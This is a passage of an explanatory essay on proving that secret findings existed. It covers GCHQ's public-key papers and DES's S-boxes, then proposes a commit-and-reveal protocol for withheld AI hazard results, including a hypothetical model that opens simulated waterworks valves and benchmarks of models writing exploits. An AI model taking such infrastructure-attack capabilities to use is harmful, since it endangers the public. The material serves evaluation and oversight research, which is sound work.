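Only 7 fits both. An eavesdropper would have to factor N first, which takes far too long if the primes are large. The RSA method, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1977, is nearly the same, but lets the receiver choose the power instead of always using N.

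Malcolm Williamson devised two further methods. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes one that works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, and the recipient adds a second lock and posts it back. The sender removes the first lock and returns the box, which the recipient can open. His later method is simpler. Two people agree on a base and a modulus, for example 5 and 23. One secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15 and does the same with 5¹⁵, sending 19. The first raises 19 to the power 6, the second raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get a remainder of 2, which they can use as a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in 1976.

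### The papers GCHQ released

GCHQ put Ellis's history on the web in December 1997. A spokesman attributed the release to a "pan-governmental drive for openness", according to a news report copied to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1997). A post by the cryptographer Matt Blaze on another mailing list independently shows that the page was online by 16 December, when he linked to it (*secret history of the development of PK crypto*, Blaze, 1997). The dates of the discoveries, however, come from the papers.

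| Idea | GCHQ paper | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Method based on factoring | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 |
| Simple key exchange | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

If the dates are right, Cocks was more than three years ahead. Williamson's priority is less certain. His 1974 paper describes only the padlock method, and he wrote up the simple exchange two months after Diffie and Hellman's first paper on encryption without a shared secret appeared. Ellis says Williamson thought of it much earlier, but that claim rests on Ellis's word. A profile of Diffie from the U.S. Department of Defense, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, dates all the GCHQ work to 1973, which doesn't match the papers.

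Historians had reason to be cautious about the rest too, because GCHQ had retyped the papers for the web and by 1999 still hadn't provided copies of the originals. Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* quotes Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, calling this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Without the originals, she could not rule out that somebody had improved the wording or the dates.

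GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, later published two of Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech at MIT, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. A Cryptography Stack Exchange user found scans of Ellis's report and Cocks's note, which GCHQ had posted only briefly. The scans matched the retyped versions except for layout and small typing errors. They still came from GCHQ, but the NSA separately released a December 1977 paper by Ellis in response to a freedom-of-information request. In it, Ellis wrote that people were considering non-secret encryption for practical use. This supports the existence of the project, though RSA was already public by then.

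The papers also contain a small inconsistency. Williamson wrote in 1974 that Cocks's method transmits two bits for every bit of message, but nothing in Cocks's note suggests this. The contributor wondered whether Williamson had seen a fuller version, or had also counted the transmission of N, which would double the total for a short message. The inconsistency slightly favours the papers' authenticity, because a forger would probably have made them agree.

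Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery independently. He had been aware of the possibility since the early 1980s, when an NSA director claimed that the NSA had found public-key methods in the early seventies. Nobody has substantiated that claim. Ellis's history also reads like an honest account. He corrects people who had credited him with Williamson's method and admits that GCHQ hadn't anticipated the published schemes based on the knapsack problem.

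The later success of RSA proves that Cocks's method was sound, much as Schrottenloher's circuits supported Google's claim about the circuits it had withheld. But it can't prove that Cocks was first, because GCHQ made its claim in 1997, twenty years after RSA became public, when a forger could have copied the mathematics from a textbook.

### What GCHQ gained and lost by its silence

Ellis defended the secrecy, arguing that most scientists realise the value of their work by publishing it, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. Campbell replied that GCHQ had gained almost nothing from its discovery. An email encryption system GCHQ later sold used public keys but was not based on any of the early work.

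Secrecy also limited who could check the mathematics. Williamson wrote, apparently in his 1976 paper, that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption" and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. An academic could have asked any specialist. After RSA was published, many people could study the same problem, and the method came into wide use.

Campbell also suggests that secrecy made the world less safe. By 1986, American instruments around a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan used RSA to help verify arms-control agreements. A leading designer of such systems had first learned of the idea from *Scientific American*. Publication in 1973 would have given designers less than three and a half extra years, and they took about nine years after RSA's publication to install the instruments. Earlier publication might have brought verification forward, but it is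 hard to say by how much, or whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it sooner.

### How differential cryptanalysis works

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and the American government adopted it in 1977. Banks used it to protect money transfers. It scrambles 64 bits of text at a time in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round it combines the text with part of the key, then looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The government published the tables but not the reasons for choosing them, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

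Someone trying to find the key can't follow a single message through the rounds, because he doesn't know what the key does to it. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. Write the difference as a string with a 1 wherever the two messages disagree. The key flips the same bits in both, so it cancels out:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

where ⊕ is the operation that compares two strings in this way.

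The tables change the difference, but they make some output differences more likely than others. Of the 32 pairs of inputs to the first table that differ by 110100, eight give an output difference of 0010, compared with two if the outputs were spread evenly. Eight of the 16 possible output differences never occur. An attacker can therefore predict, with some chance of being right, how a difference will change from round to round.

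In the last round, the attacker uses the prediction to find the key. Suppose he knows the data going into the first table before the key is added, and that the two inputs differ by 110100. If his prediction implies that the outputs differ by 0100, the inputs must have been 010011 and 100111, in either order. Comparing them with the data he knows leaves two possible values for six bits of the key, instead of 64. The prediction is wrong for most pairs, which give key values more or less at random, but with enough pairs the true value comes up most often.

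Against DES, the attack needs a very large number of pairs. The best repeating pattern survives two rounds in about one pair out of 234. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir's improved attack needs it to survive twelve rounds, which happens in about one pair out of 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴. An attacker would have to get somebody who holds the key to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text that the attacker chose.

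### The tables as an unintended commitment

Biham and Shamir were academics in Israel who had been working on the method since 1988. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. A report dated 19 July 1990 set out the method (*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir, 1990). They found that reordering DES's tables could make it over four thousand times easier to break, and concluded that the attack showed "the crucial role of the (unpublished) design rules". They drew this conclusion from the published cipher, before anyone at IBM had told them the rules.

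*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) gives fuller comparisons. The figures below are for the basic attack, which needs more messages than the improved one.

| Version of DES | Pairs of chosen messages needed |
|---|---|
| Original tables | 2⁵⁷, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Random tables that keep one DES rule, with each row containing every output once | 2⁴³ to 2⁴⁷ in the attacks they found |
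| Original tables with one entry changed | 2³⁷, or about 140 billion |
| Completely random tables | 2²⁰, or about a million, for 97% of sets |

The eight tables have 512 entries in all, and a bad change to just one can make the attack a million times easier. For example, the change might give two particular inputs the same output. The difference between those inputs then disappears whenever they turn up, which happens once in 32 pairs. In the original cipher, differences have to cancel in three neighbouring tables at once.

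Comparing DES with ciphers that use completely random tables exaggerates how unlikely its strength was, because anyone could see that each row of DES's tables contained every output once, and the designers might have had another reason for that rule. The second row of the table above is a fairer test because it covers ciphers that follow the same rule. Biham and Shamir estimated that more than 90% of those ciphers would fall to attacks of this size, while DES was at least a thousand times harder to break. Designers who followed the rule without knowing about the attack would therefore have had less than a one-in-ten chance of doing as well by luck. This is good evidence of careful design, but it doesn't prove that they knew this particular attack.

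*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) states that the DES design team, which included Don Coppersmith, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Coppersmith listed the design rules, including a limit on how often any output difference could occur and a rule that made it harder for differences to cancel in three neighbouring tables. Readers could check both rules against the tables, which had been public for seventeen years. He could have made up the rules in 1994 to fit the tables, so the stronger evidence is the tables' resistance to the attack, which was fixed when they were published in 1977.

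The tables acted like an unintended commitment. They were binding because they had been widely copied in official publications and in chips. They also hid the attack fairly well. Academics had worked out several of the design rules by 1976, but none published the method until about 1990. The tables are less useful for dating the discovery, since they show only that the designers had finished by publication. The year 1974 comes from Coppersmith's memory, or from records outsiders haven't seen.

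GCHQ's papers give an author, an exact date and a method, but readers have to trust the organisation that kept them. Anyone with a computer can test the DES tables without trusting IBM or the NSA, but the tables don't show who found the attack or whether the NSA knew about it before IBM did.

The tables also suggest a possible limit to what the designers knew. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text than the differential attack and works with text the attacker hasn't chosen. Coppersmith acknowledged that a stronger rule would have given better protection against it, but as far as he remembered the team hadn't used one. He wouldn't tell Biham and Shamir whether the differential attack was the strongest the team had known.

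Good tables also do not make the whole cipher trustworthy. An article in the offline library SolarSPELL quotes an account in which the NSA helped strengthen the tables while pressing IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. However good the tables were, trying every key would have been 256 times faster with a 48-bit key than with a 56-bit one.

### Who paid for the silence about DES

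Coppersmith explained that publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and so weakened the United States' advantage over other countries. DES users lost little by the secrecy, because their cipher was already designed to resist the attack. The suspicion of a trap door harmed IBM, and Coppersmith wrote partly to dispel it.

People who designed or used other ciphers fared worse. Biham and Shamir could break the eight-round version of FEAL, a cipher the Japanese company NTT introduced in the 1980s, using about 128 chosen messages. They could also find collisions in a version of Snefru, a hash function designed by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, in less than three minutes on a personal computer. Anyone who already knew the attack could use it against people relying on these systems, which may have been what the NSA wanted.

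After 1990, several researchers who knew the attack but not the design rules proposed replacing the DES tables with ones in which every output difference was equally common. Biham and Shamir showed that this would weaken DES, reducing the number of pairs needed for the basic attack from 2⁵⁷ to about 2³⁰, because differences could then cancel within a single table.

A developer such as Larkfield might leave similar evidence by accident. If it privately warned the makers of the waterworks software in March, and they released an update that blocked its model's method, the dated update would later suggest that somebody had known about the flaw. The update would be easier to interpret than the DES tables, because comparing it with the previous version would show exactly what had changed. But attackers could make the same comparison and learn the method before every town had installed the update.

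## Why proof that a result existed is not proof that it was dangerous

Suppose Larkfield opens its waterworks report in September. The hash matches, the timestamp is sound, and a complete public log shows that the company sealed nothing else. The journalist now knows that this document existed in March. To conclude that the result was dangerous, she has to accept five further claims:

1. The content is true, so the model really did open the simulated valves in 9 of 20 attempts.
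2. The method works outside the test, on a real controller in a real waterworks.
3. It adds to what others can already do.
4. Defenders cannot block it in time.
5. Someone able and willing to attack a waterworks would use it.

If she gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These figures are illustrative, but several fairly safe assumptions can easily lead to a doubtful conclusion. The hash and timestamp help only with the first claim, and even there they can't rule out that the staff invented the report in March.

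### Which steps mathematics can reach

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a result existed if the result concerns a program or, as in Google's case, a circuit. Whether the proof also helps show that the result was dangerous depends on what the predicate requires.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reaching a bug from doing harm with it, as Green and colleagues did for exploit proofs. It reports Claude Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench, which asks models to attack 41 patched bugs in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A program scores each attempt on 16 capabilities, from triggering the bug to running any code the attacker likes. To check the hardest capabilities, the program repeats the exploit with the computer's memory randomly rearranged. All the models could reach or trigger the bugs,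 but only Mythos Preview could run arbitrary code using the standard setup, and it did so for 21 of the 41 bugs. If the predicate required only triggering a bug, a proof would make a weak model look as dangerous as the strongest one.

How dangerous a result is also depends on the test conditions. In the main version of ExploitGym, a similar test with 898 bugs, the testers turned off some standard defences. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended bugs within the two-hour limit. A proof that one of those exploits existed would be valid, but the exploit worked against a system that was easier to attack than most real ones.

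A predicate can't test a laboratory procedure, because a program can't carry out physical steps such as growing cells. A company could prove that its recorded measurements average to a certain figure, and an instrument could digitally sign its readings, but somebody might still have put the wrong sample in the instrument.

Proofs of results about persuasion have a similar limit. In 2019, OpenAI reported a study in which 72% of one group of readers found articles by its language model GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A proof could confirm that someone had counted the answers correctly, but not that the readers existed or that other readers would react the same way.

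The third claim, that the result adds to what attackers already have, cannot be proved even for software. The predicate would have to cover every tool, document and skill already available to them, and nobody has a complete list.

### Warheads and the missing template

Physicists have tried to extend zero-knowledge proofs to physical objects. Under some possible arms-control treaties, inspectors would need to confirm that an item awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead without learning how it works. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to do this in a 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, and published a later version in *Nature* in 2014.

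In an example that explains the idea, Alice has two small bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number, without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
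4. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets.

If the last two buckets hold 700 marbles each and the bags hold 30 each, Bob counts 730 twice and can't tell how many came from the bags. If the bags hold 30 and 25, Alice can cheat only by preparing one unequal pair of buckets and hoping that Bob leaves it until last. That works one time in ten, or one in a thousand if they repeat the whole procedure three times.

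In warhead inspections, neutron counts take the place of the marbles. The inspectors and the host country first agree on a template, a reference warhead that both accept as genuine. In the 2014 version, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a warhead matching the template would bring every detector to the same total.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and the template would add 1,800 counts at one spot. The host loads that spot with 3,200. A matching warhead brings it to about 5,000, with random variation of about 71 (√5,000), and the inspector sees a featureless image. A fake that added only 1,200 would leave the spot at 4,400. That is 600 below the target, more than eight times the normal variation. The inspector decides at the last minute which detector to use on which item, so the host can't prepare a special detector for the fake.

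The inspector learns only that the item matches the template. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). A panel at Sandia National Laboratories thought this was harder than it sounded. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, observed that every item could match every other and still be equivalent to "an empty container". The panel thought the template would still have to be authenticated by some other means. For example, inspectors could take a warhead from a deployed missile and guard it from then on.

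No such template exists for a dangerous AI finding. Larkfield could compare its method with an attack that once did serious damage, but the more closely the two matched, the less the method would add to what attackers already knew.

Arms-control inspectors can also work without a template by checking agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Choosing these attributes is much like choosing a predicate. Glaser and colleagues warn that it is hard to agree on meaningful attributes, and that once thresholds are set, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. If a regulator classed a finding as dangerous whenever a model opened a valve in at least 5 of 20 attempts, a company that wanted to look important could meet that threshold by building a simulation with a weak lock.

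### A biology result outside the test

Language models have outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which led to fears that they could help a novice make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet.

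The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. Subject experts had predicted 27%, and experienced forecasters 12%. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Suppose a company had sealed a report in early 2025 that its model outscored virologists on a written test. Even if the report was accurate and a panel of experts had read all of it, the panel might still have greatly overestimated what a novice could do with the model.

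The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists or models released since, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

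The researchers used cryptographic evidence where it could help. A statistician assigned people to groups using random numbers drawn from a public source at times registered in advance, so an auditor could check that nobody had rigged the groups. To find out whether the cells were alive, they still had to stain them and put them through a counting machine.

### Finding the same flaws with public models

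Withholding a flaw keeps little from people who can find it with tools they already have. Several teams have tested whether other models can find flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found.

The security company Vidoc gave two publicly available models five of Anthropic's patched examples. Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reports that at least one of the models found three of the flaws, and that scanning each file cost less than $30. A month later, David and Gervais ran a more tightly controlled test, with fixed prompts and a fixed number of attempts (*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, 2026). Three of the six flaws they tested were also in Vidoc's set.

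| Flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 (Vidoc Security) | GPT-5.4 (Vidoc Security) | GPT-5.5 (David and Gervais) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD memory overflow | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan certificate check | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| OpenBSD network flaw | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg H.264 video flaw | Partial | Partial | 0 of 3 |
| wolfSSL certificate check | Partial | Partial | Not tested |

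GPT-5.5 found one of the other three flaws, also in FFmpeg, in two of three attempts.

Both teams told the models which file contained the flaw. That made the task much easier, because someone looking for an unknown flaw would have to search many other files and check all the false leads. In David and Gervais's test, the model Kimi K2 submitted 21 candidates, and none was the target flaw. Vidoc Security also didn't try to turn the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack. The company sells a product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers believe the model matters less than the system around it.

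Other tests suggest that even cheap models can find some of these flaws. The startup AISLE, which also sells AI security tools, showed small open models the relevant code, and they recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis, according to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a later test without hand-picked code, in which a very small model found the FreeBSD flaw again. *Code-Augur* (2026), which describes a system that directs ordinary models to search for flaws, reports that the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro found a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos had reported first. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39.

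This makes the FreeBSD flaw look fairly easy to find without Mythos Preview. The OpenBSD and H.264 flaws look harder to find, and writing exploits also seems harder without it. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly 3 to 13) on tests that mostly measure how well models write exploits. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they expected models of similar ability to be widely available in six to twelve months. An exploit that only Mythos Preview could write in April might therefore add little a year later.

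Outsiders could run these tests only on flaws that had become public, so David and Gervais had to leave out the exploits for which Anthropic had published only hashes. If those exploits are harder to produce, the tests underestimate what the model added. Once Anthropic releases the sealed exploits, a fair comparison would have to use other models that existed when they were sealed, because newer models might produce the same exploits easily.

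### GPT-2 and the search for misuse

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the staged release gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models got larger.

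Withholding GPT-2 did not stop others from obtaining its capabilities. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he had replicated it and intended to publish his copy.

The largest version also turned out to add little to the one before it. In a Cornell survey, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already available. OpenAI cited this small difference when it released the full model.

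Some of the fears were reasonable. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Defenders also had no reliable way to block such text. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, although the company had said in August that a practical detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. But by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

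That is only weak evidence that the full model was safe, because OpenAI was still withholding it while looking for misuse and admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. If OpenAI had published a hash of the model in February, it could have proved in November that the model hadn't changed, but the hash wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether propagandists would bother to use the model.

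### How much a commitment should change a sceptic's mind

Even the first of the five claims is uncertain, because whoever makes it could be bluffing. States, like companies, sometimes have reasons to look more dangerous than they are. Marleau and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein said he wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose 100 companies each announce an alarming result, and 20 of them really have one. A journalist who knows nothing else should give each announcement a 20% chance of being genuine. Now suppose that 90% of the honest companies publish a commitment, and so do 60% of the bluffers, since sealing an empty file costs almost nothing. That makes 18 honest commitments and 48 bluffs, so the chance that a company with a commitment is honest is

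18 / (18 + 48) ≈ 27%.

The commitment has raised her belief by only seven percentage points. Next, suppose every company that publishes a commitment has to open it to an independent examiner within six months. If that leaves only 10% of the bluffers willing to commit, there are 8 bluffs, and the chance becomes

18 / (18 + 8) ≈ 69%.

The cryptography is the same in both cases. The second commitment is better evidence because most bluffers are afraid to make it.

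Forced opening could also deter honest companies whose results are too hazardous to show anyone. If only 30% of the honest companies still committed, there would be 6 honest commitments and 8 bluffs, and the chance that a given commitment was honest would fall to 43%. The other 14 of the 20 genuine results would belong to companies that had refused to commit, and would probably include the most dangerous ones.

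Even 69% is only the chance that the company has the result it claims. If the other four claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that the result is dangerous is about 28%, or about 11% with the voluntary commitment.

The waterworks manager may not need much more than that. Suppose he thinks that a genuine result has a 10% chance of leading to an attack on his plant, and that an attack would cost $2 million. If the chance that the result is genuine is 27%, his expected loss is about $55,000, and if it is 69%, about $138,000. He should change the password in both cases, but spend $100,000 on new control software only in the second.

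### What a commitment still achieves

A commitment gives a company a reason to report accurately, even if nobody can yet tell whether the result is dangerous, because the company can't revise its report after an attack. If Larkfield states in its sealed report that staff with the manual and an older model failed at the same task, others can later repeat that comparison and check whether the company was wrong.

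Opening some commitments also demonstrates the hazard. Anyone with the old version of a program can run an exploit against it and see what it does, without having to trust the company that found it. An expert may also be able to judge how much the exploit adds to those already known. For one of the V8 bugs, the known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build ExploitBench, had discussed the same approach with another exploit writer, and they had rejected it as too complex. This is good evidence that at least two specialists thought the exploit impractical, though another group might have managed it in secret.

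A result can become more or less dangerous while it is sealed. The French team's 1939 note on chain reactions became more dangerous, whereas a software exploit usually becomes less dangerous as people install the fix. An examiner who opens a report years later therefore has to work out what attackers and defenders could have done when the company sealed it.

Laboratory hazards are harder to demonstrate. A reader of an opened biology report would have only the company's account of the experiment, and someone would have to repeat the work to confirm it. If the report is right, repeating the work would recreate the hazard, so a cautious regulator might prefer to leave the report unconfirmed.

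## A commit-and-reveal protocol for withheld AI hazard findings

A commit-and-reveal protocol lets the owner of a finding seal it now and open all or part of it later, under rules the owner announces at the start. Nobody seems to have published a complete protocol for dangerous AI test results, but clinical trials, software disclosure and AI auditing already use most of the parts, and a developer such as Larkfield could combine them.

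| Step | Existing practice | Published proposal | Untested suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the test and its danger threshold | Clinical-trial registers | | A sealed register for hazardous AI tests |
| Seed the test with a later random number | Group assignment in Hong and colleagues' biology trial | Bayer and colleagues' rule for showing that a document is recent | Using the number to set up an AI test |
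| Seal the record in one hash tree | Timestamping services | | A fixed place for each file |
| Enter the root in a numbered public log | Anthropic's ledger, without an outside timestamp for each entry | Haber and Stornetta's linked certificates | A log that covers every registered test |
| Give a custodian a readable copy | Outside reviewers who read unredacted reports | Confidential review panels | A public receipt that the copy matches the root |
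| Set a review date and name who decides | Disclosure deadlines for software flaws | | A public vote at every review |
| Report withdrawals and missed dates | Withdrawn entries in Anthropic's ledger | | Automatic overdue notices |

### Registering the waterworks test

On 1 March, two days before its announcement, Larkfield writes a test plan. The plan names the model version, the simulated waterworks and the grading program, and fixes the number of attempts at 20. Under the plan, a result is dangerous if the new model opens the valves at least 5 times in 20 while the best public model, given the same task and the manual, succeeds no more than once. Larkfield hashes the plan with a nonce and publishes the hash as entry 211 in the log.

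A model with a true success rate of 5% would reach five successes by luck in about 0.3% of tests, and a model with a true rate of 45% would get fewer than five in about 2%. The comparison with the public model matters more than the exact cut-off, because the public model would also get past a weak lock in the simulation, and the result would then miss the threshold.

Larkfield could still have run the test in February and written a plan to suit the result. Ruling this out requires a test that depends on something nobody knew on 1 March. The drand network's signatures also serve as public random numbers, so the plan can name a round due at noon on 2 March. Larkfield's software uses that round's signature to set the tank levels and label the valves. The company could still have rehearsed in February, or it could run all twenty attempts several times and keep the best set. A short deadline for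 entering the results makes repeated runs harder but doesn't prevent them.

Unreported attempts are a known problem in AI testing. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the developer as Meta and places the tests before the release of Llama 4. The protocol requires a later entry for every registration, giving either a result or a reason for abandoning the test, so a company in that position would have had to account for all 27 versions.

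If staff find a danger by accident, Larkfield can log the discovery as unplanned and then register a fresh test to confirm it.

### Eight files under one root

After the test, Larkfield puts the record into eight files:

1. The test plan, including the threshold.
2. The model version, as a hash of its weights (the numbers that training sets), with the settings used.
3. The simulated waterworks.
4. The prompts.
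5. The grading program.
6. The raw transcripts.
7. The scores of both models.
8. An assessment of who is exposed and what would protect them.

It hashes each file with its own nonce and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. On 3 March it publishes the root as entry 212. The nonce matters most for the scores, because only 21 × 21 = 441 pairs are possible.

A dishonest depositor could put a different score table in each of the eight places and later open whichever one suited them. To prevent this, the log's rules fix what belongs in each place. A score table counts only if it comes from the seventh place, and an opening must use exactly three sibling hashes, so that nobody can hide more files lower in the tree. Forbidding sibling hashes altogether would be even safer, but then Larkfield would have to open everything or nothing.

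*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), a paper on testing the security of AI agents, already uses hashes to lock its grading records. Two reviewers graded 96 records without knowing which model had produced each one, and they agreed on all 96. But the evidence that the reviewers worked independently is kept in private files, so readers cannot check it.

Larkfield gives a readable copy of all eight files to the government's AI evaluators, who act as custodian. They recompute the root, compare it with entry 212, and read enough to confirm that the files contain what the list describes. Then they sign a public receipt. Brackwell, which never ran a test, would fail this check. A signals intelligence agency would be a poor custodian because it might prefer to keep a working attack for its own use. Larkfield also sends the method to the software's makers, who need it to write a fix.

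Entry 212 gives 1 September as the latest review date. The condition for a full opening is that every waterworks using the software has installed the fix. The entry also lists the five people who decide, who come from the regulator, a waterworks association, the software's makers, a university and an independent testing group. Any three can order an opening, and Larkfield has no vote. On the review date, the five must publish the result of a vote, even if they decide to open nothing.

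If 1 September passes without a new entry, the log's operator, which must be independent of Larkfield, marks entry 212 as overdue. If Larkfield withdraws the finding because the simulator was faulty, the entry stays in the log with the date and the reason. The custodian adds a note on whether it has seen the fault for itself.

### What each reader sees

| Reader | Day 0, 3 March | Review, 1 September | Opening, the following 1 March |
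|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The root, an outside timestamp, the custodian's receipt, the review date and the deciders' names | The test plan, the scores, the vote and the reason for keeping the rest sealed | All eight files, unless the deciders hold one back |
| Auditor | The test plan, model version, grading program and scores, plus a list of all Larkfield's registered tests | Records of who has installed the fix | The same files as the public |
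| Government evaluator | All eight files, and access to the model to repeat the test | The results of its own test on the fixed software | The same files as before, and permission to publish its notes |

The auditor doesn't need the prompts or the transcripts, because its job is to check whether Larkfield followed the rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this confirmatory assessment, in which the assessor examines how a developer carried out its own tests and whether those tests support its conclusions. Only the government evaluator, which holds the transcripts, can check that the grading program gives 9 out of 20.

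By September the makers have released a fix, but forty towns still haven't been able to install it. The deciders vote four to one to open only the test plan and the scores. Larkfield releases those two files, their nonces and the sibling hashes, and the journalist checks them against the root from March. She learns that the company set its threshold at 5 before the test, and that its model scored 9 and the public model scored 1. She doesn't learn how the model opened the valves, provided Larkfield kept the method out of both files. The deciders should always open the plan and the scores together, because a score means little to a reader who can't see the threshold.

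By the following March every town has installed the fix, and the deciders open the rest. If the same prompts worked on another company's controllers, the deciders could hold back the prompts and transcripts and open the other six files.

### Proving what the model wrote

Until the opening, the public has to trust the government evaluator about the transcripts. A cryptographic proof could reduce that trust. In verifiable inference, the owner of a model proves that

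*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *y* is the text the model produced, *W* its weights, *x* the prompt, *r* a random seed, and *F* the calculation that turns these into text. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights beforehand, so it can't switch to a different model later.

These proofs used to be impractical for large models, and many still are. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token run of GPT-2 Large took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads. (A token is a word or part of a word.) *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports close to 15 minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and 86 to 174 tokens a minute for a leading system that proves whole generated texts. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports about 2,700 tokens a minute for a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, costing 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The systems below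 ran on different hardware, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures come from Solberg's account of that system, which Anthropic built.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
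| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

Suppose each of Larkfield's twenty attempts fits into 16,384 tokens. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove a text of that length with the 32-billion-parameter model, so all twenty would take about 2 hours 13 minutes and cost roughly $5.50 at the same hourly price. A company could easily afford that, but it would face other limits.

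Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model completely. He therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, and by default each proof checks only the token that follows a 1,024-token passage. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without a limit on the number of proofs. The design stores about 32 bytes of encoded data per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

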